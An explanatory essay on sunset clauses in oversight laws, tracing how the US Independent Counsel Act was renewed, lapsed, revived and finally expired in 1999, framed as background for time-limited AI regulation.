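# Sunset clauses in oversight laws: the expiry of the Independent Counsel Act in 1999 and the renewal of time-limited AI regulation

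## What a sunset clause does and what the independent counsel was for

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature acts to keep it. Legislatures attach these clauses to tax cuts, surveillance powers and experimental programmes, among other things. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes temporary laws as a significant portion of what Congress handles, with a long history in the United States and elsewhere.

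One of the best-known American examples is the law on independent counsels, prosecutors whom a panel of judges appointed to investigate presidents, cabinet members and other high officials. Congress passed it in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, and set it to expire after five years. Congress renewed the law in 1983 and 1987, later let it lapse and then revived it, and let it expire for good in 1999 without voting to repeal it. Several laws and bills on artificial intelligence now have expiry dates too. Which of the pressures that ended the 1978 law would also act on rules that make AI companies report incidents, submit to audits or obtain licences?

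If the legislature has not acted by the expiry date, the law lapses. A lapse, the period after expiry when the law is not in force, may last a few weeks or forever, since Congress can revive an expired law whenever it has the votes. The default at expiry is the legal position that results if the legislature does nothing. It may be an older statute, an official's ordinary discretion, or no rule at all. Drafters often add a savings clause, which lets pending matters, such as an unfinished investigation or trial, continue after the rest of the law has ended.

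### What Congress must do to renew a law

To keep a law that has a sunset clause, Congress must pass a reauthorisation, a new act that extends the old one and often amends it. The sunset clause does not by itself speed up that bill, which faces the same obstacles as any other. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for members, describes the stages a bill goes through.

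The bill goes first to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair decides which ones get attention. A chair who dislikes the expiring law, or who has other priorities, can decline to take up the renewal. If the committee does take it up, members vote on amendments and then, by majority, on sending the bill to the full chamber. In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders largely control what happens next. They can use a quick procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote, or they can have the Rules Committee set the terms of debate, after which a simple majority is enough.

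Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. The majority leader usually brings up a bill by asking for unanimous consent, and a single objection defeats the request. The Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor* (2017) explains that senators often warn the leader of an objection in advance, a notice called a hold, and the leader then frequently does not ask. The alternative is a formal motion to take up the bill, which senators can normally debate without limit. To end that debate, supporters need cloture, which requires sixteen senators to sign a motion and three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 members, to vote for it two days of session later. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow. Supporters may have to do this twice, once to reach the bill and once to finish it, even though the final vote takes only a simple majority.

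Neither party can normally supply sixty votes. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, but will still need Republican help to pass most legislation. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that the party is divided over whether to change the filibuster rule.

Both chambers must then approve identical text before the two-year Congress ends, or supporters have to start again with a new bill. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which rarely happens. So when a law exposes the president to investigation, the person with the most to fear from it ordinarily has to accept its renewal.

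### Who has to find the votes

Repeal faces the same obstacles. Opponents of a permanent law must get a repeal bill past the committee chair, the 60-vote threshold and the president, and supporters keep the law if they stop the bill at any one of those points. A sunset clause reverses these positions, because supporters must pass a new act to keep the law, and it expires if opponents block that act at any one point.

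A sunset clause raises the support a law needs to survive in the Senate. Suppose that every senator has a fixed view of a law and that each side uses every delay it can. A permanent law is safe while at least 41 senators back it, because a repeal cannot then reach 60 votes. A law with an expiry date needs 60 backers to be renewed. If 41 to 59 senators support the law, it survives only if it is permanent. In practice, senators trade favours and Congress often folds renewals into large spending bills that few members want to block, but permanent laws still have the advantage.

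*The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, a law review note, defends expiry dates on the ground that they replace a presumption that a power will continue with a presumption that it will end. The executive must then justify keeping the power, and Congress can remove it by doing nothing. The argument is persuasive for laws that give the government power, but it applies poorly to laws that supervise powerful officials or companies. Those under supervision gain if Congress does nothing, and whoever wants the supervision to continue must justify it, perhaps years after the scandal that prompted the law.

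The policy that applies after a law expires matters as much as the vote count. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on the permanent policy that takes over at expiry, and on whether certain key legislative actors can accept it. Those who could block renewal may renew a law they dislike if they find the permanent policy intolerable, but if they can accept it, they can let a law die that most of their colleagues favour.

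### Dates that end a power and dates that do not

The word "expired" has a much milder meaning when applied to an authorisation of appropriations, a provision in which Congress sets out how much money it envisions for a programme, often for a fixed number of years. When those years are up, the agency normally keeps its legal powers, and Congress can keep funding the programme. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), published in August, lists 1,447 authorisations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began. Congress had provided $494 billion for 2026 in connection with 512 of them. Another 308 were due to expire before the year ended. House and Senate rules can bar spending that lacks a current authorisation, but the chambers have often waived them. The number of expired authorisations has grown since the office's *Expired and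 Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, which counted 1,264, with $516 billion provided in connection with 491 of them.

A sunset clause in the strict sense ends the legal power itself, and funding cannot restore it. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* makes the same distinction. It tracks clauses that define an agency's authority to act up to a certain date, and generally leaves authorisations of appropriations to the budget office's list. A review clause is weaker than either. It requires someone to evaluate a law by a set date, but the law does not expire automatically, so it stays in force even if the evaluation is late or nobody reads it.

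The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 set two five-year limits with different effects. In Title IV, the U.S. Congress created an Office of Government Ethics and authorised up to $2 million a year for it over five fiscal years, but nothing in that title ended the office or its duties after that. In Title VI, Congress created the prosecutors later known as independent counsels, and the chapter establishing them was to expire after five years.

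### The problem that Congress was trying to solve

The president appoints the Attorney General, who runs the Justice Department and serves in the cabinet. When evidence of a crime points to the president or another cabinet member, the investigation may be under the control of the suspect's colleague and, ultimately, of the president, even if the president is the suspect. Congress created the independent counsel with this conflict of interest in mind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* (2002), and Watergate had just been a vivid example.

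In 1972, burglars broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate complex in Washington, and suspicion of a cover-up soon reached Richard Nixon's White House. To win confirmation as Attorney General, Elliot Richardson promised the Senate an independent prosecutor and appointed Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor. Justice Department regulations stated that the Attorney General would "not countermand or interfere with" the prosecutor's decisions. In October 1973, when Cox insisted on obtaining tapes of Nixon's conversations, the president ordered Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post, and the next in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox. The press called the evening the Saturday Night Massacre. Public anger eased somewhat only when the department appointed a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, within a few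 weeks.

Only a Justice Department regulation guaranteed Cox's independence, and the president could still find someone in the department willing to fire him. In 1978 Congress responded by putting the guarantee into a statute and having judges choose the prosecutor.

### How a case moved through the 1978 law

A case began when the Attorney General received specific information that a covered official had committed a federal crime more serious than a petty offence. The law covered the president and vice president, cabinet members, senior staff in the White House and the Justice Department, the leaders of the Central Intelligence Agency, the head of the Internal Revenue Service and the officers of the president's national campaign committee. Some officials remained covered after they left office.

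The Attorney General then had up to 90 days for a preliminary investigation. If the matter was too unsubstantiated to warrant further investigation, the Attorney General sent the judges a memorandum explaining why, and the case ended there. Otherwise, or if the 90 days ran out without a decision, the Attorney General had to ask the judges to appoint a prosecutor.

Congress deliberately limited this first inquiry. The *Independent Counsel Reauthorization Act of 1987* gave the Attorney General 15 days to decide whether an allegation was specific and came from a credible source, and allowed only those two factors to be considered at that stage. During the next 90 days, the Attorney General could not convene a grand jury, issue subpoenas, plea bargain or grant immunity. These limits guarded against an Attorney General who might bury a case while appearing to investigate it. They also left the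 Attorney General with few tools for clearing an innocent official, so a plausible accusation could go forward largely because nobody had been able to test it.

Only the Attorney General could ask the court to appoint an independent counsel. The judges could not overrule a refusal; under the 1987 version of the law, they could at most send it back for a fuller explanation. Members of the House or Senate Judiciary Committee could request an independent counsel in writing, and the minority party's members could do so on their own if a majority of them agreed. The Attorney General had to reply with reasons but did not have to grant the request.

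The three judges sat as a special division of the federal appeals court in Washington. The Chief Justice assigned them for two years at a time, giving priority to senior and retired judges. One had to come from the Washington court, and no two could come from the same court. They served part-time, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency. They acted only on request, choosing the prosecutor and defining which matters the prosecutor could pursue. They made 20 appointments between 1978 and 1999.

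From that point the statute gave the prosecutor "full power and independent authority" over the case, a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court quoted when it upheld the law in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). The prosecutor could summon grand juries, challenge claims of privilege in court, bring charges and hire staff. The Justice Department had to suspend its own work unless the prosecutor agreed otherwise, and the Attorney General kept direct control only over certain decisions about wiretaps. Congress authorised "such sums as may be necessary" for the work and set no deadline. It also required the prosecutor to send the House any substantial and credible information that might be grounds for impeachment.

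After Cox's dismissal, the drafters took particular care over removal. Short of impeachment, only the Attorney General, acting personally, could remove the prosecutor, and only for "extraordinary impropriety", disability or some other condition that substantially impaired the work. By 1987 "good cause" had replaced "extraordinary impropriety". The Attorney General had to report the reasons to the judges and to both Judiciary Committees, and the prosecutor could sue for reinstatement. A president who wanted to remove a prosecutor would therefore need an Attorney General willing to defend the dismissal in court.

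Under the sunset clause in its last section, the chapter would "cease to have effect five years after the date of the enactment". A savings clause exempted matters already before a prosecutor, who alone judged whether they needed to continue and when they were complete, so an investigation could outlast the law by years. Congress kept nearly the same wording in later versions. The final version, whose five years ran from the 1994 renewal, is still in the U.S. Code as *Termination of effect of chapter* (2020).

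Inaction therefore had opposite effects for the Attorney General and for Congress. If an Attorney General let 90 days pass without deciding, the law required a request for a prosecutor, but if Congress let five years pass without renewing the law, no new prosecutors of this kind could be appointed. After expiry, the Attorney General would still have general authority to hire outside lawyers and put them in charge of a case, the kind of authority on which Cox's appointment had rested. Anyone able to block renewal who found that arrangement tolerable only had to wait for the law to expire.

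## The independent counsel law is renewed, lapses and is revived, 1978 to 1994

The law would have expired in October 1983 under its original sunset clause. When senators began their first full review, in the spring of 1981, the judges had appointed only two special prosecutors, the statute's term at the time for independent counsels. Both had investigated aides to President Jimmy Carter over alleged cocaine use, and neither had brought charges.

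### Two drug cases and the renewal of 1983

The first case under the law arose after federal prosecutors in June 1979 charged the two owners of Studio 54, a New York nightclub, with skimming money and evading tax. The owners' lawyers offered information about alleged drug use by Hamilton Jordan, Carter's chief of staff, if the government would drop the charges. The Justice Department refused, but it now had a specific allegation against an official covered by the law, so Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti had to investigate.

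Civiletti concluded that the evidence did not warrant prosecution, but he still had to request a prosecutor. He could not rule out further investigation without compelling several witnesses to testify, which the law forbade at that stage. The prosecutor, Arthur Christy, spent six months on the case and held about 100 interviews, and in May 1980 a grand jury voted unanimously against an indictment.

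Christy also passed on drug allegations against Timothy Kraft, the manager of Carter's re-election campaign. According to Civiletti, Christy thought they had little merit. Civiletti again could not rule out the need for further investigation, and in September 1980 the judges appointed Gerald Gallinghouse, who put off using a grand jury until after the election. Kraft resigned from the campaign because of the publicity and sued, arguing that the law was unconstitutional. Gallinghouse found no basis for a charge and closed the case in March 1981.

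The Senate Subcommittee on Oversight of Government Management held hearings on the special prosecutor law in May 1981 (*Special Prosecutor Provisions of Ethics in Government Act of 1978*, 1981). William Cohen, a Republican from Maine, chaired the subcommittee, and Carl Levin, a Democrat from Michigan, was a member. They held the hearings then because no special prosecutor was at work for the first time in over a year, so they could criticise the law without interfering in a case.

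The new Reagan administration wanted the law repealed. In April 1981 Attorney General William French Smith wrote to the Senate's lawyer that the law appeared "fundamentally to contradict the principle of separation of powers". The subcommittee rejected the Justice Department's call for repeal but accepted much of the criticism. Jordan and Kraft had gone through long and costly investigations of allegations that prosecutors would have ignored if someone had made them against a private citizen.

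Congress followed most of the subcommittee's advice in the *Ethics in Government Act Amendments of 1982* (1983). It replaced the name "special prosecutor", which recalled Watergate, with "independent counsel". The Attorney General could now weigh an accuser's credibility, had to follow the Justice Department's ordinary prosecution policies, and could close a case after finding "no reasonable grounds" for going further. These changes would probably have spared Jordan a special prosecutor. An official whom the counsel did not indict could ask the judges to reimburse legal fees that an ordinary suspect would not have had to pay. Congress also made a counsel easier to dismiss by requiring only "good cause".

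The subcommittee wanted to cover the president's family by name, but Congress let the Attorney General use the procedure for anyone whose investigation might create a personal, financial or political conflict of interest.

The Senate passed its bill in August 1982, and both chambers agreed on a final text in December. President Ronald Reagan signed it on 3 January 1983, more than nine months before the deadline, and a new five-year period began that day. Congress had examined two real cases, then found and repaired a specific defect, which is the kind of review that defenders of sunset clauses hope for.

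### The renewal of 1987

By the next deadline, in January 1988, independent counsels were investigating much more serious matters. In December 1986 the judges had appointed Lawrence Walsh, a former federal judge and a Republican, to investigate the Iran-Contra affair. Officials in the Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support the Contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. Reagan was a possible subject of the inquiry.

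The Senate voted 85 to 10 in November 1987 to renew the law, although the administration had attacked the bill as unconstitutional, the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Renew Law Giving Powers to Independent Counsels* reported. Senators voted 49 to 46 against extending the law to members of Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *The House* recorded the same dispute in the other chamber, where Daniel Lungren, a California Republican, asked whether members were going to clean up their own House. William Hughes, a New Jersey Democrat, answered that the law existed to deal with an administration investigating itself, and that this conflict does not arise when the Justice Department investigates a legislator.

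Hughes had the stronger legal argument, since the Attorney General does not work for Congress. But the exemption helped the law's opponents politically, because they could accuse its supporters of imposing a burden on others that they refused to accept themselves.

The final text passed the Senate by 85 to 7 and the House by 322 to 90, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Both majorities were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Reagan signed the act on 15 December 1987.

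Congress gave the Attorney General more discretion in 1983 and took some of it back in 1987. The 1987 renewal introduced a 15-day limit on the first look at an allegation and barred the Attorney General from weighing anything beyond the allegation's specificity and its source. Congress changed direction because the complaints about the law had changed. In 1981 senators worried about officials being harassed over trivial charges, but by 1987 the Justice Department was under investigation, and the administration it belonged to openly wanted to be rid of the law.

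### Morrison v. Olson

The Justice Department's constitutional objection was already in the courts. The case had begun in 1982, when two House subcommittees demanded documents from the Environmental Protection Agency about its enforcement of the Superfund law on toxic waste. Reagan ordered the agency to withhold them. The House Judiciary Committee later suggested that Theodore Olson had given misleading testimony about the dispute while head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The committee's chairman asked for an independent counsel, and the judges eventually gave the case to Alexia Morrison. When she issued subpoenas, Olson challenged the constitutionality of the independent counsel law.

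In January 1988, weeks after the renewal, the federal appeals court in Washington held the law unconstitutional. While the law's constitutionality was unsettled, the Attorney General gave some independent counsels parallel appointments under Justice Department rules, so that their cases would not depend on the statute alone.

On 29 June 1988 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the law by 7 votes to 1. Justice Anthony Kennedy took no part. (The Congressional Research Service's 2002 history of the law gives the vote as 8 to 1, which is wrong.)

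The Constitution requires the president to nominate principal officers and the Senate to confirm them, but Congress may let courts appoint "inferior officers". Chief Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion first held that an independent counsel was an inferior officer, because the Attorney General could remove the counsel and the job covered one limited matter and ended with it.

Removal was the harder issue. Olson's side argued that prosecution is an executive function and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who performs it. Rehnquist asked instead whether the "good cause" rule prevented the president from ensuring that the laws are faithfully executed. He concluded that it did not, since the Attorney General could still dismiss a counsel who misbehaved. Congress had relaxed a much stricter removal standard in 1983, which probably helped.

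Finally, Rehnquist found that neither Congress nor the courts had gained power at the president's expense, since only the Attorney General could start the process and the judges could not supervise a counsel's work. He thought that Olson's stricter reading of the Constitution drew from its general language "more than the text will bear".

Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, thought this balancing was irrelevant. He argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, that criminal prosecution is a purely executive power, and that the law was invalid because it took exclusive control of that power away from the president, however small the loss. He also doubted that the arrangement was fair. An ordinary prosecutor has many cases and limited money and has to decide which crimes matter, whereas a counsel appointed to pursue one person has every reason to keep going.

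The majority settled whether Congress had the power to pass such a law. Scalia's remarks on fairness concerned whether the law was a good idea, and its critics made much the same points for the next decade. He also observed that legislators would find it hard to vote to repeal something called the Ethics in Government Act. The sunset clause allowed the law to lapse without a repeal vote.

### Why the law lapsed in 1992

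The 1987 renewal was due to expire on 15 December 1992. By then Walsh had been at work for six years, and the breadth, length and expense of his inquiry had drawn increasingly sharp criticism of the law. Samuel Dash, former chief counsel of the Senate Watergate Committee, recalled in his 1999 *Statement of Samuel Dash* to a Senate committee that critics had called Walsh a "rogue elephant" running a "political witch hunt".

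Bob Dole, the Senate's Republican leader, estimated the cost at more than $40 million in late 1993, while Dash said critics put it at $60 million.

The complaint about length was weaker than it sounded, because complex cases are slow whoever runs them. Levin pointed out in 1993 that the Justice Department's own investigation of fraud in Pentagon purchasing, known as Ill Wind, had already taken six years, and that the department had investigated Representative Joseph McDade for four years before charging him with bribery. Cohen added that the department also devoted substantial resources to individual suspects. Their comparison does not answer Scalia's point, however, because the department, unlike an independent counsel, has many other cases and must keep deciding whether each one is still worth the money.

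Bush's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1992) on the Senate renewal bill, S. 3131, said the president's senior advisers would recommend a veto. It called independent counsels "completely unaccountable" for practical purposes and free of the spending controls on other parts of government. It objected to their published reports because Justice Department guidelines generally forbid releasing information about investigations, partly to protect innocent people. It also said the department could handle such cases itself.

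The remaining objection was that the bill did not treat members of Congress like executive officials. President George Bush had promised in April 1992 to veto any bill that continued to give members special treatment. That demand was awkward for supporters because the Senate had refused in 1987 to cover its own members.

Democrats controlled both chambers and could pass the bill despite the veto threat, but they had little time. The Congressional Record's *Courts* index lists an analysis of S. 3131 on 5 August 1992, and the Texas A&M University Libraries catalogue dates a House hearing on the companion bill to 10 September. Congress adjourned for the year on 9 October (Satterfield 1993, *A Tale of Sound and Fury*). Senate Republicans, who had the right to unlimited debate, needed to hold out for only a few weeks, and they did. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Roanoke Times* later attributed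 the lapse to Republican opposition, which the *Los Angeles Times* described as a filibuster.

The same Congress also failed to reauthorise the Endangered Species Act and the main laws on hazardous waste and water pollution. Unlike the independent counsel law, these three stayed in force, because only their funding authorisations had expired.

The law lapsed after a minority in Congress blocked its renewal, with the president ready to veto it. No majority of either chamber voted to end it, so Dash overstated what happened when he recalled that Congress let the law lapse "in outraged protest" against Walsh.

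Supporters also had some reason to stay calm. A presidential election was weeks away, and the savings clause kept Walsh in office even if the statute lapsed. The Texas Observer (1992) quoted Representative Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, promising that the issue would return the next year "when, God willing, we have a President who recognizes" the law's value.

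Opponents of the statute were content with the Attorney General's discretion to appoint outside lawyers, which William Barr, Bush's Attorney General, had used even while the statute was in force. One of his appointees, Frederick Lacey, examined how the Justice Department had handled a bank's illegal loans to Iraq. Lacey reported to Barr, who could dismiss him at will. Critics called Lacey's finding of no misconduct a whitewash, and suspected that Barr made such appointments to avoid asking the judges for an independent counsel.

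Walsh's best-known provocation came too late to have caused the lapse. On 30 October 1992, four days before the election and three weeks after Congress had left, he announced a new indictment of Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary. The announcement enraged Republicans, and Dole called for an investigation of Walsh. Bush lost the election and pardoned Weinberger on Christmas Eve, nine days after the law expired. The savings clause had preserved Walsh's authority to prosecute, but the pardon ended the case.

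### Reno makes the case for the law

The lapse lasted 562 days. The first sign that it would end came from the Justice Department, which had fought the law hardest. In 1993 Attorney General Janet Reno, President Bill Clinton's appointee, testified in favour of bringing it back. Dash told the Senate that every Attorney General before her had opposed the law.

Reno had spent 15 years as a prosecutor in Dade County, Florida, and she praised the department's career lawyers. But she argued that an Attorney General, who serves at the president's pleasure, has "an inherent conflict" in any investigation of senior officials, however honest the people doing the work, and that the public cannot have confidence in the result. She acknowledged real concerns about cost but thought the need for the law far outweighed them. She thought it "neither fair nor valid to criticize the act for what politics has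 wrought". In her view, the Iran-Contra case proved the law was necessary, because an investigation under the Attorney General could not have convinced the public that it was thorough and impartial.

The American Bar Association, the campaign group Common Cause and Archibald Cox, the prosecutor Nixon had fired, also rejected the complaints about Walsh. Dash quoted Reno at such length in 1999 to embarrass her, because she had since changed her mind. His selection is therefore hostile, but the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Backs Return of Outside Counsels* (1993) confirms that both Clinton and Reno endorsed the bill, even though the law could be used against their own administration.

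Levin's new bill, S. 24, reached the Senate floor in November 1993. Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican, proposed letting the president, instead of judges, appoint a special counsel inside the Justice Department when a conflict of interest arose. The Senate set his amendment aside. It also voted 67 to 31 against requiring an outside prosecutor whenever members of Congress were accused of a crime, but it allowed the Attorney General to request one. The Senate passed the bill on 18 November by 76 to 21.

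Dole still opposed the bill and denounced Walsh's "runaway investigation", but Republican leaders had given up trying to delay the vote, so he bargained instead. He won limits on how a counsel's final report could describe people who had not been convicted. He also won earlier court review, after two years or $2 million in spending, of whether an investigation should end.

### Whitewater and the revival of 1994

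The revival is often attributed to Whitewater, a failed Arkansas property venture in which Bill and Hillary Clinton had been partners with James McDougal, who owned a savings bank that later collapsed. The Congressional Research Service attributes the 1994 act "in large part" to the controversy. The timing suggests that the revival came about more gradually. When the Senate voted in November 1993, the case some Republicans wanted investigated was an allegation that Commerce Secretary Ronald Brown had taken at least $700,000 from the Vietnamese government, which Brown dismissed as absurd. Whitewater became urgent over the following weeks, before the House voted.

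In January 1994, with no statute in force, Reno appointed a prosecutor on her own authority. She chose Robert Fiske, a New York lawyer and former federal prosecutor, and the department's rules gave him almost the same powers as an independent counsel appointed under the statute. Although Fiske was a Republican, Republican leaders questioned his impartiality because a member of Clinton's cabinet had chosen him. Reno had predicted this problem when she testified that conflicts of interest undermine confidence whatever the prosecutor's merits.

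On 10 February 1994 the House voted 356 to 56 to revive the law. Roanoke Times' *House Backs Independent Counsels* (1994) reported that Republican leaders had changed their position late in 1993, as a possible Whitewater investigation loomed, and endorsed renewal with added controls. Republicans voted 112 to 54 in favour, but ProPublica's *House Vote 23* shows that Newt Gingrich, then the second-ranking House Republican, voted no. So did Richard Armey and Tom DeLay, who became his chief lieutenants after the party won the House that autumn.

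The House approved the final version in June by 317 to 105, and Clinton signed it on 30 June 1994. In his signing statement, *Statement by the President* (1994), he called the law "a foundation stone for the trust between the Government and our citizens". He rejected opponents' claims that it was a partisan weapon against Republican presidents and a waste of money.

The *Independent Counsel Reauthorization Act of 1994* addressed some of the objections Bush's officials had raised two years earlier. Counsels had to spend with due regard for expense, follow the Justice Department's spending policies where they could without losing their independence, and assign an employee to certify that spending was lawful. Congress's auditors would check the accounts. The Attorney General now had 30 days instead of 15 for an initial review of an allegation. Congress renewed the sunset clause for another five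 years by replacing "1987" with "1994".

These controls covered money and procedure. They did not require a counsel to justify continuing a weak case, except through the court review that Dole had secured, and they did not make it easier for the Attorney General to close one early.

Reno asked the judges to let Fiske carry on as independent counsel under the new law. On 5 August 1994 they chose Kenneth Starr instead, reasoning that someone the administration had appointed would not appear independent of it. Starr, a former appeals court judge, had represented the Bush administration before the Supreme Court as solicitor general.

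Dash cited the investigations of Vincent Foster's death as evidence that the method of appointment mattered. Fiske concluded that Foster, a White House lawyer who died in 1993, had killed himself, and critics accused Fiske of protecting the White House. Starr investigated again and reached the same conclusion, which most people accepted. Dash made a similar argument about Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's Attorneys General. Two independent counsels declined to charge Meese, and the press accepted their decisions. These comparisons have some force, but they cannot separate the effect of the method of appointment from that of the person appointed. Clinton's opponents may have believed Starr about Foster because they thought he was unfriendly to Clinton.

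### Whose party was under investigation

Attitudes to the law often depended on who was the target. As early as 1981 the Senate subcommittee noticed that some people who had written or supported the law were criticising it, after its first two cases had targeted Carter's aides. Republican senators filibustered renewal while Walsh was pursuing Republican officials, and stopped when a Democrat became president. By 1998, with Starr investigating Clinton, liberals who had once dismissed Scalia's dissent were passing copies of it around.

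At least 30 of the 85 senators who first voted for renewal in November 1987 were Republicans, since Democrats held at most 55 seats. They backed it while Walsh was investigating a Republican White House. Six years later, under a Democratic president, opposition in the Senate had risen from 10 votes to 21.

According to Voteview, 23 House members voted against the final version of the Ethics in Government Act in 1978, 90 against the final text of the 1987 renewal and 105 against that of 1994. The 1978 figure is not strictly comparable, because that vote covered a whole package of ethics rules. Even so, opposition to the law grew under presidents of both parties, and by 1994 it had a larger core of principled, or at least consistent, opponents than ever before.

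Party interest had a clearer effect on how hard opponents were willing to fight. Republicans had more than the 41 senators needed for a filibuster in both 1992 and 1993, and Dole disliked the law in both years. The 1992 filibuster protected a Republican administration, but one in 1993 would have protected a Democratic administration, which hardly any Republican could have justified to voters. Because a law with a sunset clause lapses if opponents block its renewal, that difference in effort is decisive.

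Cohen and Levin broke the pattern by supporting the law under presidents of both parties. Cohen defended it against his own party's Justice Department in 1981. The Congressional Record's *Cohen, William S* index links him to the 1987 renewal bill, introduced while Reagan's White House was under investigation, and he co-sponsored the 1993 bill, when the target was likely to be a Democrat. Levin sponsored renewal under Bush and again under Clinton. Both had examined the law closely since 1981 and had backed changes to fix it, which gave them a stake in it apart from any one case.

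Levin held to his position even after Starr's investigation led to the impeachment of a president from his own party. The day before the law was due to expire, he joined Joseph Lieberman, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Arlen Specter and Susan Collins in introducing a bill to renew it for another five years (Congressional Record, *Independent Counsel Reform Act of 1999*, 1999). Collins had been staff director of Cohen's subcommittee in 1981.

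## Why Congress let the independent counsel law expire in 1999

On 29 June 1999, Levin and three co-sponsors introduced a bill to save the law, but they did not expect it to succeed. Specter, a co-sponsor, conceded that there seemed to be a consensus against renewal, and Lieberman, another, expected a struggle to change his colleagues' minds. The law expired the next day, and neither chamber had voted on the bill.

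Before Congress let the law expire, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held five days of hearings between 24 February and 14 April, and a House subcommittee held two in March. The first hearing came twelve days after the Senate had acquitted President Clinton in an impeachment trial that rested on an independent counsel's evidence. The Senate committee's transcript, *The Future of the Independent Counsel Act* (1999), opens with a statement by the chairman, Fred Thompson, a Tennessee Republican, who said that anyone who wanted to keep the law had to make the case for it. He doubted that further amendments would fix the law. Over three renewals Congress had changed its coverage, deadlines, reporting duties and cost controls, but the same complaints had recurred.

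### What twenty investigations produced

By then the judges had appointed independent counsels for 20 investigations. Two concerned officials in the Carter administration, seven in Reagan's, one in Bush's and seven in Clinton's. The judges kept the subjects of the other three under seal. The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978* lists the investigations and their costs. The costs come mostly from audits by Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, which generally counted cash paid out.

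Twelve of the 20 investigations ended without an indictment. The table shows the other eight, with costs up to September 2005 because several offices kept working for years after the law expired.

| Independent counsel | Main target | Appointment to final report | Outcome for the main target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitney North Seymour | Michael Deaver, former Reagan aide | 1986–1989 | Convicted of perjury | $1.6 million |
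| Lawrence Walsh | Oliver North and others, Iran-Contra | 1986–1993 | North's convictions did not survive appeal | $47.9 million |
| James McKay | Franklyn Nofziger, former Reagan aide | 1987–1988 | Conviction overturned on appeal | $2.8 million |
| Arlin Adams, then Larry Thompson | Samuel Pierce, Reagan's housing secretary | 1990–1998 | Not charged | $29.4 million |
| Kenneth Starr and two successors | Bill Clinton | 1994–2002 | Not charged | $73.6 million |
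| Donald Smaltz | Mike Espy, Clinton's agriculture secretary | 1994–2001 | Acquitted | $25.2 million |
| David Barrett | Henry Cisneros, Clinton's housing secretary | 1995–2004 | Pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour | $24.4 million |
| Ralph Lancaster | Alexis Herman, Clinton's labour secretary | 1998–2000 | Not charged | $6.0 million |

When the law expired, Deaver was the only main target whose conviction still stood. Cisneros pleaded guilty more than two months later, in September 1999, and Clinton eventually pardoned him.

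Those figures understate what the counsels achieved, because the counsels convicted many people other than their main targets. The investigation of Pierce's department, which had steered housing grants to well-connected consultants and developers, brought 11 guilty pleas and six convictions, one of which an appeals court reversed. Walsh obtained seven guilty pleas. A counsel who closes a case without charges may also have done the job well. Susan Collins told the Senate that an official cleared by an outsider could credibly reclaim a reputation, but that people would remain suspicious if the Justice Department made the same decision.

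The 20 investigations cost about $228.7 million in total, and the five most expensive accounted for 88 per cent of that. Half of the 20 cost less than $2.2 million each. Levin told the Senate that investigations outside the top five had cost less than $1 million on average. Their final average was nearer $1.9 million, partly because two of them were still open when he spoke.

Thompson thought the law had worked in lower-profile cases and broken down as the target's rank rose. Curtis von Kann's investigation of Eli Segal, a White House official accused of a conflict of interest, fits that view because it took nine months, cost about $628,000 and ended without charges. But rank does not explain everything, since Pierce's case took more than eight years and Espy's more than six, although neither man was especially powerful. Smaltz put Espy on trial over gifts from companies that his department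 regulated, called more than 70 witnesses in seven weeks, and lost on every count.

### From an Arkansas land deal to impeachment

Starr did more than any other counsel to turn opinion against the law. His original mandate covered the Clintons' dealings with the Whitewater company, James McDougal's savings bank and a small lender. In that part of the investigation, a Little Rock jury convicted James and Susan McDougal and Governor Jim Guy Tucker of Arkansas, and others pleaded guilty.

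Starr's mandate then grew four times. Three expansions in 1996 added the dismissal of White House travel staff, the White House's handling of confidential FBI files, and possible false testimony to Congress by Bernard Nussbaum, a former White House lawyer. The fourth came in January 1998, after Linda Tripp, a government employee, took tapes of her conversations with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, to Starr's office. Paula Jones, a former Arkansas state employee, was suing Clinton for sexual harassment, and the tapes suggested that Lewinsky would lie under oath in the case to hide an affair with him.

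Critics thought Starr had moved from one subject to the next until he found something. According to Dash, however, Starr had told the Justice Department that he might lack jurisdiction over the Lewinsky matter and asked whether it wanted the case. Two officials listened to the tapes, and Reno quickly decided that the matter had to be investigated and that her department could not do it. She could have asked the judges for a different counsel, who would have needed a new office and staff, but she gave the case to Starr, whom many Democrats already regarded as an enemy of the president. Specter said publicly at the time that this was a mistake because people would take it as proof of a vendetta.

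In September 1998 Starr sent the House a report under the clause that required independent counsels to report possible grounds for impeachment. He argued that the evidence met the statutory standard, though he could have forwarded the evidence alone, and Levin called the report a brief for impeachment. The House impeached Clinton that December for perjury and obstruction of justice.

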